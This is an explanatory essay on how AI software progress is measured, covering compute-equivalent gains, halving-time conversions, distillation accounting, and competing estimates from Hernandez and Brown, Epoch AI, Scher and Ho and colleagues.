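# How fast AI training software improves, and how separate gains from algorithms and data combine

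## What a software speedup is and how it is expressed

Developers train an AI model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on a large body of data. The model's performance depends on how many operations they run and how well they use them. Over the past decade, researchers have found better model designs, training procedures and data, so a developer can now reach a given level of performance with a small fraction of the computation it took a few years ago. This trend is called software progress. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considers that name a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

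Forecasters combine the yearly software gain with the yearly growth in computing budgets to estimate when AI might reach some capability, so an error in the gain compounds each year. The gain also affects how soon a company with fewer chips can match the leaders, and how quickly a fixed limit on training computation comes to allow more capable models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. Its drafters assume that the computation needed for any given capability falls threefold each year.

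### Compute, loss and the curve between them

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For a language model, it can be estimated from the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens D (words or fragments of words) it processes during training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train.

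In the main stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is its average error at this task on text that the developers have held back, and lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, a fitted formula of the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as N and D increase. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, take the constants of one well-known fit and work out the compute required for a given loss, assuming that the developer splits it between parameters and data in the best way: C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5. On this formula a loss of 2.69 costs 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP and a loss of 2.19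 costs about 4.9 × 10^21. Halving the distance to the floor takes some 90 times more compute. A change in method that lowers the loss only a little can thus be worth a great deal of compute, and this is one reason why software gains sound so large when people quote them as multiples.

People who use a model care little about its loss, so researchers also look at benchmark scores, the share of questions or tasks in a fixed test that a model gets right. These scores are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. There is also no obvious way to equate ten points on a mathematics test with ten points on a test of general knowledge.

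A software speedup can be expressed as the factor by which a better training method reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. If performance is plotted against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each method traces a rising curve, and a better method's curve lies further to the left. In an example from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, an innovation worth a factor of two lets a developer get 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so a method that saves the same factor at every budget shifts the whole curve left without changing its shape.

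### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

One method's compute-equivalent gain over another is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. For example, if method A needs 10^22 FLOP to score 60% on a test and method B needs 2.5 × 10^21, B's gain over A is 10^22 / (2.5 × 10^21) = 4. Amodei's "compute multiplier" is the same idea.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, hold compute fixed instead. They compare two models with the same training compute C, one with the improvement and one without. They then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match the improved model's performance, and report the gain as C′/C. In the invented case, B at 10^22 FLOP performs as well as A would at 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the gain is again 4. The two definitions agree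 as long as B saves the same factor at every compute budget. Some improvements save a larger factor at larger budgets, so Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute and treat any single multiplier as its value at one chosen budget.

The measured speedup depends on how the two versions are compared. Davidson and colleagues stipulate that developers train both versions as efficiently as each method allows, since a badly tuned A would make B's gain look too large. They also define the gain for a particular benchmark and family of models. Teaching a model to use a calculator might improve its results on arithmetic problems as much as a fivefold increase in training compute but not help with translation, whereas the extra compute would probably help with both.

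Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. If method B has a gain of 4 over method A, a developer who trains with method B using 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^22 FLOP, measured in units of method A. The figure is meaningless without the reference method, because the same run has an effective compute of 10^22 FLOP in units of method B.

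Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of this kind. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and by their measurements of image recognition, each FLOP became about 25 times more productive. They multiplied these figures to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. The estimate relies on a thought experiment about how much compute it would have taken to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Nobody ran that experiment, and Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

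Training budgets can rise even while software progress rapidly reduces the compute needed for a fixed result. Amodei writes that companies put the savings entirely into training smarter models, because more capable systems are worth so much to them.

### From a single gain to a yearly rate

A software gain can mean what one innovation contributes, what all innovations contribute over some period, or how much they contribute per year, and people often quote a figure without saying which they mean. Hernandez and Brown's study includes all three. GoogLeNet, a 2014 design for image recognition, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, to reach AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed. Over the seven years, that is a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months, or a factor of 1.68 a year.

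These figures are not interchangeable. Amodei says that frontier companies regularly find innovations worth about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and every once in a while 10 times, while his guess for the overall rate is about 4 times a year. Calculating that rate from single innovations would require knowing how many arrive each year and how much their effects overlap. Converting a cumulative gain to a rate requires knowing the length of the period, and short periods can be misleading. The invented gain of 4 is a factor of 2 a year if B appeared two years after A, and 16 a year if it appeared after six months. Hernandez and Brown give the example of a system for playing the video game Dota, whose developers retrained it two months later with a fifth of the compute. Over a full year, that pace would yield a factor of 15,625. Hernandez and Brown caution that such a result, mostly the work of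 one research group, belongs to a different regime from the progress of a whole field.

Rates come in three notations. A halving time is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half; some papers call the same number a doubling time, because effective compute doubles meanwhile. If the halving time is h months, the factor a year is

F = 2^(12/h), and in reverse h = 12 / log2(F).

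The number of powers of ten a year, also called orders of magnitude, is log10(F).

| Halving time | Factor a year | Powers of ten a year | Cumulative factor over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.68 | 0.23 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 0.45 | 23 |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.60 | 64 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 16 | 1.20 | about 4,100 |
| 2.05 months | 57.5 | 1.76 | about 190,000 |

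Small differences in the yearly factor grow quickly over time. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about 8 months for language models, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.83 a year. Other writers usually round this to 3. Over ten years, 2.83 compounds to about 33,000 and 3 to about 59,000. Converting halving times to yearly factors also reverses the ends of a range, because a shorter halving time means a larger factor. Their 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year.

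### What counts as software

Every definition of training software includes the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of computations inside it. It also includes the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, and the other settings of the run. Together these make up the model recipe. The best-known change in architecture is the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI's broad definition of software also includes better training data, which developers can get by filtering out poor text, changing the mixture of sources or generating new text with an existing model.

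Researchers agree less on whether to count work that makes chips run the same operations faster. FlashAttention, a way to carry out one of the Transformer's main steps, saves time and energy, but Gundlach and colleagues note that it does not change the number of FLOP. Ho and colleagues list it among the field's advances, even though their measure, which is based on parameters and tokens, does not capture it. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips, while Amodei counts running more efficiently on the hardware as a compute multiplier.

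Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), objects that the wider count can lead to double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then returns to 60%. Its engineers may report a 1.5-fold gain. An outsider who has already recorded the larger cluster as growth in compute and then multiplies by 1.5 counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes adds that such gains are limited because no one can use more than 100% of a chip. His objection seems right for any estimate that multiplies software gains by hardware growth, and counting the FLOP actually performed avoids the problem. The wider count is still sensible for a company that only wants to know what it will pay.

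Improvements added after pretraining raise another difficulty. Davidson and colleagues apply the compute-equivalent gain to tools such as web browsers, to prompt wording, and to scaffolding, which is code around a model that divides a task into steps and passes information between copies of the model. Ho and colleagues exclude all of these. Many of these improvements require little or no extra training compute but increase the compute used for each answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking a model to reason step by step multiplies the compute per answer by about ten. A measure based only on training compute includes the benefit but leaves out this extra compute.

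### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes two kinds of progress that a single yearly figure tends to blur. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has already reached. Measuring it requires release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the improvement that better software brings, for a given amount of compute, to the best models anyone can build. It is harder to observe because it depends on how old methods would have performed at compute levels where nobody tried them. Researchers usually estimate this by training models of several sizes with an old method, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating.

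The speeds can differ in either direction. Followers know that the goal is attainable, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on text from the leader's model, which makes catch-up faster. But catch-up figures begin only when a capability first appears, so they miss whatever made it possible. Hernandez and Brown think this omission is large. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it played Go as well as the later AlphaGo could easily have required 1,000 times as much compute or more. Records of falling compute requirements don't include that saving, because nobody built the scaled-up DQN. For the same reason, they think their own figure of 44 may strongly underestimate progress in image recognition.

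### The accounting problem of distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only the student's training, as is usual, gives a more than thirtyfold gain. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, for a slightly weaker model. The true saving depends on how many students developers train from the same teacher. With ten such students, the average compute per student, including an equal share of BERT's training, would be 13% of BERT's.

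Effective compute is a worse measure of gains from distillation. A developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP can distill the resulting model into one that needs much less compute, but, as Epoch AI observes, distillation does not allow higher capabilities at 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying 10^25 by a distillation gain of 30 gives an effective compute of 3 × 10^26, but distillation alone cannot produce a model of that quality. It shifts the curve left only at capability levels that an existing teacher model has already reached.

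Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other researchers excluded them from their main analysis, reasoning that compute spent elsewhere distorts the relation between a model's capability and its own training run. Scher calls this exclusion unprincipled for estimating catch-up, because later developers will by default use existing models to train new ones, and a realistic estimate should include that help. He acknowledges that companies sometimes cut off access to their models, which would slow followers down. Scher has the better case on catch-up, though the exclusion is sound for measuring progress at the frontier. It is hard to apply, however, because developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model or which model they distilled it from.

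## Comparing models that reach the same score with less compute

Analysts can measure catch-up progress without any theory of how performance depends on compute. They choose a level of performance, such as a score on a benchmark, and find the first model that reached it. Then they find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. They plot the base-10 logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. The steepness of the line is the rate of progress in powers of ten per year.

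Most of the problems with this method come from a lack of data. Many developers do not publish how much compute they used, so the figure is often a guess, and few models reach a given score with less compute than every earlier model.

### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown largely avoided guesswork about compute by training most of their models themselves. They took public code for well-known image-recognition models and trained each on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until it matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. To calculate the training compute, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the data) and by the number of epochs needed to reach that accuracy.

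The 44-fold saving came in five steps. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet 44 times less. The models saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but about 2.6 times more operations in each, while EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer epochs and half the operations per epoch.

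Even with this much control, small decisions affected the result. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps over time, the measured efficiency of the newer models often rose by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but had reached 78.8% after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the headline figure would have been 30 instead of 44. Over seven years, though, that difference changes the yearly factor by less than 6%. The later studies of language models cover shorter periods, so an error of the same size would change their yearly factors more.

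Progress looked faster on other tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. It matched another system, from one year earlier, with 9 times less. In Go, AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor from about a year earlier. Each figure compares just two systems, and the Go result came from a single research group.

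### How the choice of threshold changes the answer

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that a figure like 44 depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. An old design can easily reach a low target with extra compute, so a new design seems to save little, but the old design may be unable to reach a high target with any feasible amount of compute, which makes the saving look enormous.

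In a hypothetical case, an old design's accuracy levels off at 85% no matter how long it is trained, and a new design's levels off at 95%. To reach 70%, the old design might need ten times as much compute as the new one. To reach 84%, it might need several thousand times as much, and it could never reach 86%. For real image-recognition models, Epoch AI estimates that the measured pace of progress could vary by around a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets.

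Hernandez and Brown had the same worry and repeated their measurement at a higher accuracy, the 92.9% reached by the later model ResNet-50. They found that the compute needed fell tenfold over four years and that efficiency doubled every 17 months, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level. The agreement surprised them. It is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from two accuracy levels on one dataset, and both comparisons end with EfficientNet models.

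The direct method avoids the most extreme version of the problem because it starts counting only once a model has reached the target score. But the rate then depends on which model reached it first and how inefficiently that model used compute. Among language models, a slight change in the target score can change the rate by far more than a factor of ten.

### One slope worked by hand

Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family are enough to show the arithmetic for language models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens. With a 10% allowance for post-training, the 6ND rule gives

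1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

About seven and a half months later Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scores higher when it reasons before answering. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The compute ratio is 8.6 × 10^24 / 7.8 × 10^23 ≈ 11.
- The base-10 logarithm of 11 is 1.04.
- Seven and a half months is 0.625 years, so the slope is 1.04 / 0.625 ≈ 1.67 powers of ten a year.
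- The yearly factor is 10^1.67 ≈ 47, a halving time of about 2.2 months.

If one of the two compute figures is wrong by a factor of 2, the yearly factor could be as low as 15 or as high as 140. The same mistake in a seven-year comparison would change the yearly factor by only about 10%.

The newer model took one-eleventh of the compute to train, but it costs more to use. It produced about 60 million tokens in completing a standard set of tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and running the tests cost roughly $38 instead of $3.40, an elevenfold increase. Reasoning does not explain the whole saving in training compute. The base versions of the two models, before instruction tuning or training to reason, perform very similarly, and the smaller one still took about a tenth of the compute.

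### Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used the Qwen pair to sanity-check a much larger study. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he fitted lines for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, correcting a few entries he believed were wrong, and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten widely used benchmarks. His main analysis includes only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely".

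Scher set a threshold at every five points of the index and fitted a separate line for each. Any model that reaches or exceeds a threshold counts towards it, so one capable model that used little compute can set the record for lowest compute at several thresholds.

| Score reached | Powers of ten a year | Factor a year | Record-setting models | First to last record-setter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
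| 5 | 1.20 | 16 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 70 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 5 |
| 15 | 1.04 | 11 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 8.6 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 2.32 | 210 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 9 |
| 30 | 1.22 | 17 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 8 |
| 35 | 1.41 | 26 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 8 |
| 40 | 1.22 | 17 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 8 |
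| 45 | 4.48 | 30,000 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 0 |
| 55 | 1.05 | 11 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 5.7 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 0 |

Scher chose the weights subjectively, giving more to thresholds at which many models had set records and none to those with only two. He also gave less weight to the lowest thresholds, because the data contain few weak early models. For example, GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3 in 2022, but there is no compute estimate for it.

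The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 57 a year (which Scher rounds to 60) and a halving time of two months. The median slope is 1.21, or a factor of about 16 a year and a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher considers both summaries reasonable.

Much of the gap between 60 and 16 comes from the threshold of 45. Its line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with roughly a tenth as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher himself notes that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. Without this threshold, and with his other weights unchanged, the weighted mean falls to about 25 times a year (1.39 orders of magnitude). The median hardly moves, so 16 is the better summary of this table.

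The slopes in the twelve rows are also not fully independent. At each of the five thresholds from 30 to 50, the last model to set a record came out on 10 September 2025, so a wrong compute estimate for one model released that day could change all five slopes.

Scher also tried other selections of models. With only the "confident" compute estimates, the weighted figure is 47 and the median is 13. With every model that has a compute estimate, whatever its quality, they are 55 and 70, and the slope at the threshold of 50 implies an absurd factor of more than 10^16 a year. His overall guess for catch-up progress, over the recent past and the following year, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The guess also takes earlier studies into account, and he treats the falling price of using AI models as slight evidence for a lower rate.

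### The same procedure with a different score

A month before Scher, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same procedure for language models in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used it to check a fitted statistical model that put progress at about sixfold a year. Their measure of capability combines results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

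Ho and colleagues divided this scale into overlapping buckets 0.3 units wide. In each bucket, they took the first model with a known training compute and each later model that used less compute than any before it, then fitted a line if there were at least three models. From the lowest bucket to the highest, the compute needed fell each year by factors of 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2, with a median of 10. The factors of 400 and 300 come from buckets that share most of their range (1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6), so they are probably one anomaly counted twice.

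Models in a bucket this wide are only roughly equal in capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so two models in the same bucket can be more than six months of frontier progress apart. If the first model is near the top of the bucket and a later model that used less compute is near the bottom, part of the apparent reduction in compute comes from the later model's lower capability.

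Short intervals cause the same problem here as in Scher's data. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a 5^12-fold reduction in compute, or about 244 million-fold. Ho and colleagues consider the direct method quite unreliable and trust their statistical model slightly more. They also measured how capability rose among models with similar training compute. The median gain was 0.4 units a year, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

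Scher was unconvinced by their preference for the statistical model. Its key parameter, the rate at which capability rises with compute, rests on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama, while the direct method draws on many more. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that he worried less about the number of models than about how widely the results varied and how much they depended on choices that should not matter.

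### Objections to the estimate of 60

Shah raised several further objections in the comments on Scher's post. He suspected at first that the result came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. When a trend line starts from an inefficient model, part of the drop in compute reflects that model's inefficiency. Shah suggested estimating the rate of catching up with models like these separately from the rate for the more efficient GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

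In reply, Scher removed both models and ran the analysis again. The weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. He had also tested each threshold by leaving out one record-setting model at a time. At a threshold of 45, the slope never fell below 3.5 powers of ten a year, so Grok 3 alone does not account for the outlier. Shah conceded the point, although he thought the drop in the weighted figure was still large for two data points and preferred the median. Results at other thresholds were less stable. At 10, where only three models set records, the slope ranges from 0.06 to 7 powers of ten a year, depending on which one is removed.

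Scher replied that the spread of the results was a reason he distrusted any particular number, but that even the lower results were mostly above the 3 times a year he had previously believed. That reply is only partly convincing, because the method is biased upward. A line through successive record lows can never show compute requirements rising. Even if software did not improve, the lowest of a growing number of noisy compute estimates would keep falling. Scher lists this sensitivity to noise as a major limitation. An early version of his analysis gave about 200 times a year because Epoch AI's database contained wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

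#### Scores that overstate later models

Shah also argued that later models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both would raise scores without a matching rise in ability, and Scher accepted both as important limitations. The index has a related bias because it includes tests that require a model to use software tools over many steps, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

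Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from benchmarks that they do not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes a very large distortion from developers targeting benchmarks less likely for models in general. The distortion could still be large for the small, low-compute models that set the records, because their developers may well have aimed more narrowly at the tests.

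Another commenter pointed out that some index scores for older models are estimates of unclear origin, and that the early part of several lines depends on them. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself, the median was still about 17 times a year and the weighted figure rose to about 70.

#### Reasoning and the cost of answers

Later models are also more likely to have been trained to reason, and Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting. He asked why this should count against the estimate, since an earlier analyst would have treated the arrival of the Transformer as progress, not a distortion. Shah answered that the point of measuring catch-up is to find out what a given level of performance costs. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but it no longer is once a model can score higher by generating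 more text per answer.

Scher thinks these running costs seldom matter for dangerous uses of AI, because they are small compared with what a serious attacker could spend. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah agreed about tasks that models could already do but thought costs would matter for harder ones. Scher's choice is defensible if the question is who can train a model of a given ability. But the elevenfold rise in the cost of running the Qwen tests suggests that his figure is too high as a measure of the total resources needed to do a task.

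#### Models with no compute estimate

Neither analysis can include models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate with any confidence, which excludes many of the best closed models. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute. If so, including o1 would make the line at that threshold start lower and fall less steeply. Missing an efficient model at the start of the sequence makes progress look too fast, while missing one at the end makes it look too slow. Shah expected missing models to bias the estimate downwards more often than upwards.

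### Where the forecasts ended up

The argument narrowed the disagreement considerably. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher had predicted that a year later, the least training compute any model had needed to reach 65 would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times less, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, or about 13 times less, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. He added that this test would tend to overstate what he meant by catch-up progress, but he agreed that 3 times a year was too low.

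The date for the prediction has passed. To settle it, someone would need to use the late-2025 version of the index to score the recent models trained with the least compute. Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, lead author on the Rosetta Stone paper, calls the direct method the "lines on a graph" approach. He complains that each line is fitted to only a handful of points, and he treats the 30,000 figure as an obvious outlier. His own best guess for software progress, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That estimate falls well inside Scher's interval, though it covers more than catch-up.

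### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho's review also compares two OpenAI models over a longer period: GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025. They took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic subjects. Ho estimates how much more compute a model like GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, based on the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's GPT models that do not reason before answering. Spread over the years between the two releases, the estimate is a 2- to 5-fold gain in compute efficiency per year.

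The estimate has biases in both directions. OpenAI's later GPT models benefited from better methods as well as more compute, so the relation overstates the effect of compute and makes the rate look too low. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, which raises its score by using more computation per question and makes the rate look too high.

This range is compatible with Scher's median only if progress has sped up. A rate of 5 times a year for five years gives a total factor of 3,125. If the last two years contributed 16 times each, or 256 together, the first three must have contributed about 12, or 2.3 times a year, which is quite possible. At 2 times a year, however, the five-year total is only 32, less than the 256 from just two years at Scher's rate.

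## Statistical models that separate time from scale

A regression does not need two models to perform equally well, so it can use hundreds of models, while a line through record-setting models uses only a handful. The analyst collects each model's performance, size, amount of training data and release date, then fits a formula that predicts performance from the other three. The analyst attributes improvement associated with size and data to scale, and improvement associated with release date, among models of equal scale, to software progress.

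In its simplest form, the formula is

ln L = a − b ln C − sY

where L is loss, C is training compute and Y is the year. The slope b is the effect of compute, and s is the yearly fall in ln L when compute stays the same. One year of software progress lowers the loss as much as adding s/b to ln C would, so the factor a year is e^(s/b). If s and b are both 0.05, for example, the factor is e, or about 2.7.

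Software progress is therefore the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists attribute to productivity because growth in labour and capital does not account for it. An error in b affects the result twice. If the analyst's b is too low, too much of the improvement is attributed to software, and dividing by the same low b inflates that amount further.

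Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pioneered this approach for AI with image-recognition models tested on ImageNet. They estimated that every nine months, innovations halved the compute needed to reach the same performance, a factor of 2.5 a year. Their 95% interval, 4 to 25 months, includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured on the same dataset. They found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much to progress as growing compute.

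### Effective parameters and effective data

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues adapted the method to text. They took the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and replaced the parameter count N and the token count D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. If β′ is positive, a billion tokens in a later year do the work of more than a billion in the reference year. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

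L = E + (A/N^α) e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α × α′ and β_year = β × β′. The regression estimates α, β, α_year and β_year, and dividing each yearly term by its exponent recovers α′ and β′. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′, and the halving time in years is ln 2 / (α′ + β′).

The estimates in the 2024 preprint show how the pieces fit together:

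- For parameters, α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, so α′ ≈ 0.06.
- For data, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, so β′ = 0.90.
- The sum is 0.96, and 0.693 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

The preprint itself reports 8.4 months, which differs slightly because it is the median of many fits to randomly resampled versions of the data.

### The dataset and the choice of formula

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 had the loss, publication date, parameter count and dataset size that the formula requires. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight powers of ten. The losses come from three old, widely used test sets: Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2. Few researchers ever ran 2012 models on newer, more demanding tests. The main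 analysis uses at most three models from any one paper because results from the same team tend to be similar.

They compared around 90 versions of the formula by cross-validation. For each version, they left out one model, fitted the formula to the others, predicted the missing model's loss and repeated this for every model. In the version they preferred, A and B differ between test sets, while the exponents and the rates of progress are common to all three. They set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from the data. This version explains about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses.

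Several other versions predicted almost as well, including some in which α and β change over time. If these exponents change, new methods reduce the resources needed by a larger factor at some scales than at others. The preferred version's good predictions are therefore not evidence that its constant rate of progress is right.

### Eight months, with two different intervals

The preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, both give a halving time of about eight months in their abstracts, but with very different intervals.

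| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | About 8 months (95% interval: around 5 to 14) | About 8 months (90% interval: around 2 to 22) |
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

A 90% interval should normally be narrower than a 95% interval. Here it is much wider because the two abstracts describe different kinds of uncertainty. The preprint's abstract matches the results from the preferred formula alone, so it reflects only which models happened to be in the dataset. The interval in the NeurIPS abstract matches the pooled results and also includes the disagreement between formulas. (The body of the paper calls the pooled interval 95% in one place and 90% in another.)

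A range of 2 to 22 months corresponds to a yearly factor of between 64 and 1.5. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty, because cross-validation could not single out a best formula, though Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of its very fast end. The headline estimate was stable between the two versions, but the estimate from the preferred formula rose from a factor of 2.7 a year to 3.9.

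Inconsistent testing adds more uncertainty. In the fitted model, a year of software progress lowers perplexity, which is e^L, by about 10%. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That reduction equals more than three and a half years of progress at 10% a year. They expect such cases to affect few of their models. Vocabulary size also affects perplexity, but controlling for it only changed the preprint's estimate from 8.4 to 8.0 months. Longer contexts, which give a model more preceding text to predict from, may matter more. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that longer contexts lower the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress does.

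Ho and colleagues also tested for a change in the rate of progress by allowing one rate before a cutoff year and another after it. Progress was faster after every cutoff from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They caution that the test is too weak to rule out a modest acceleration.

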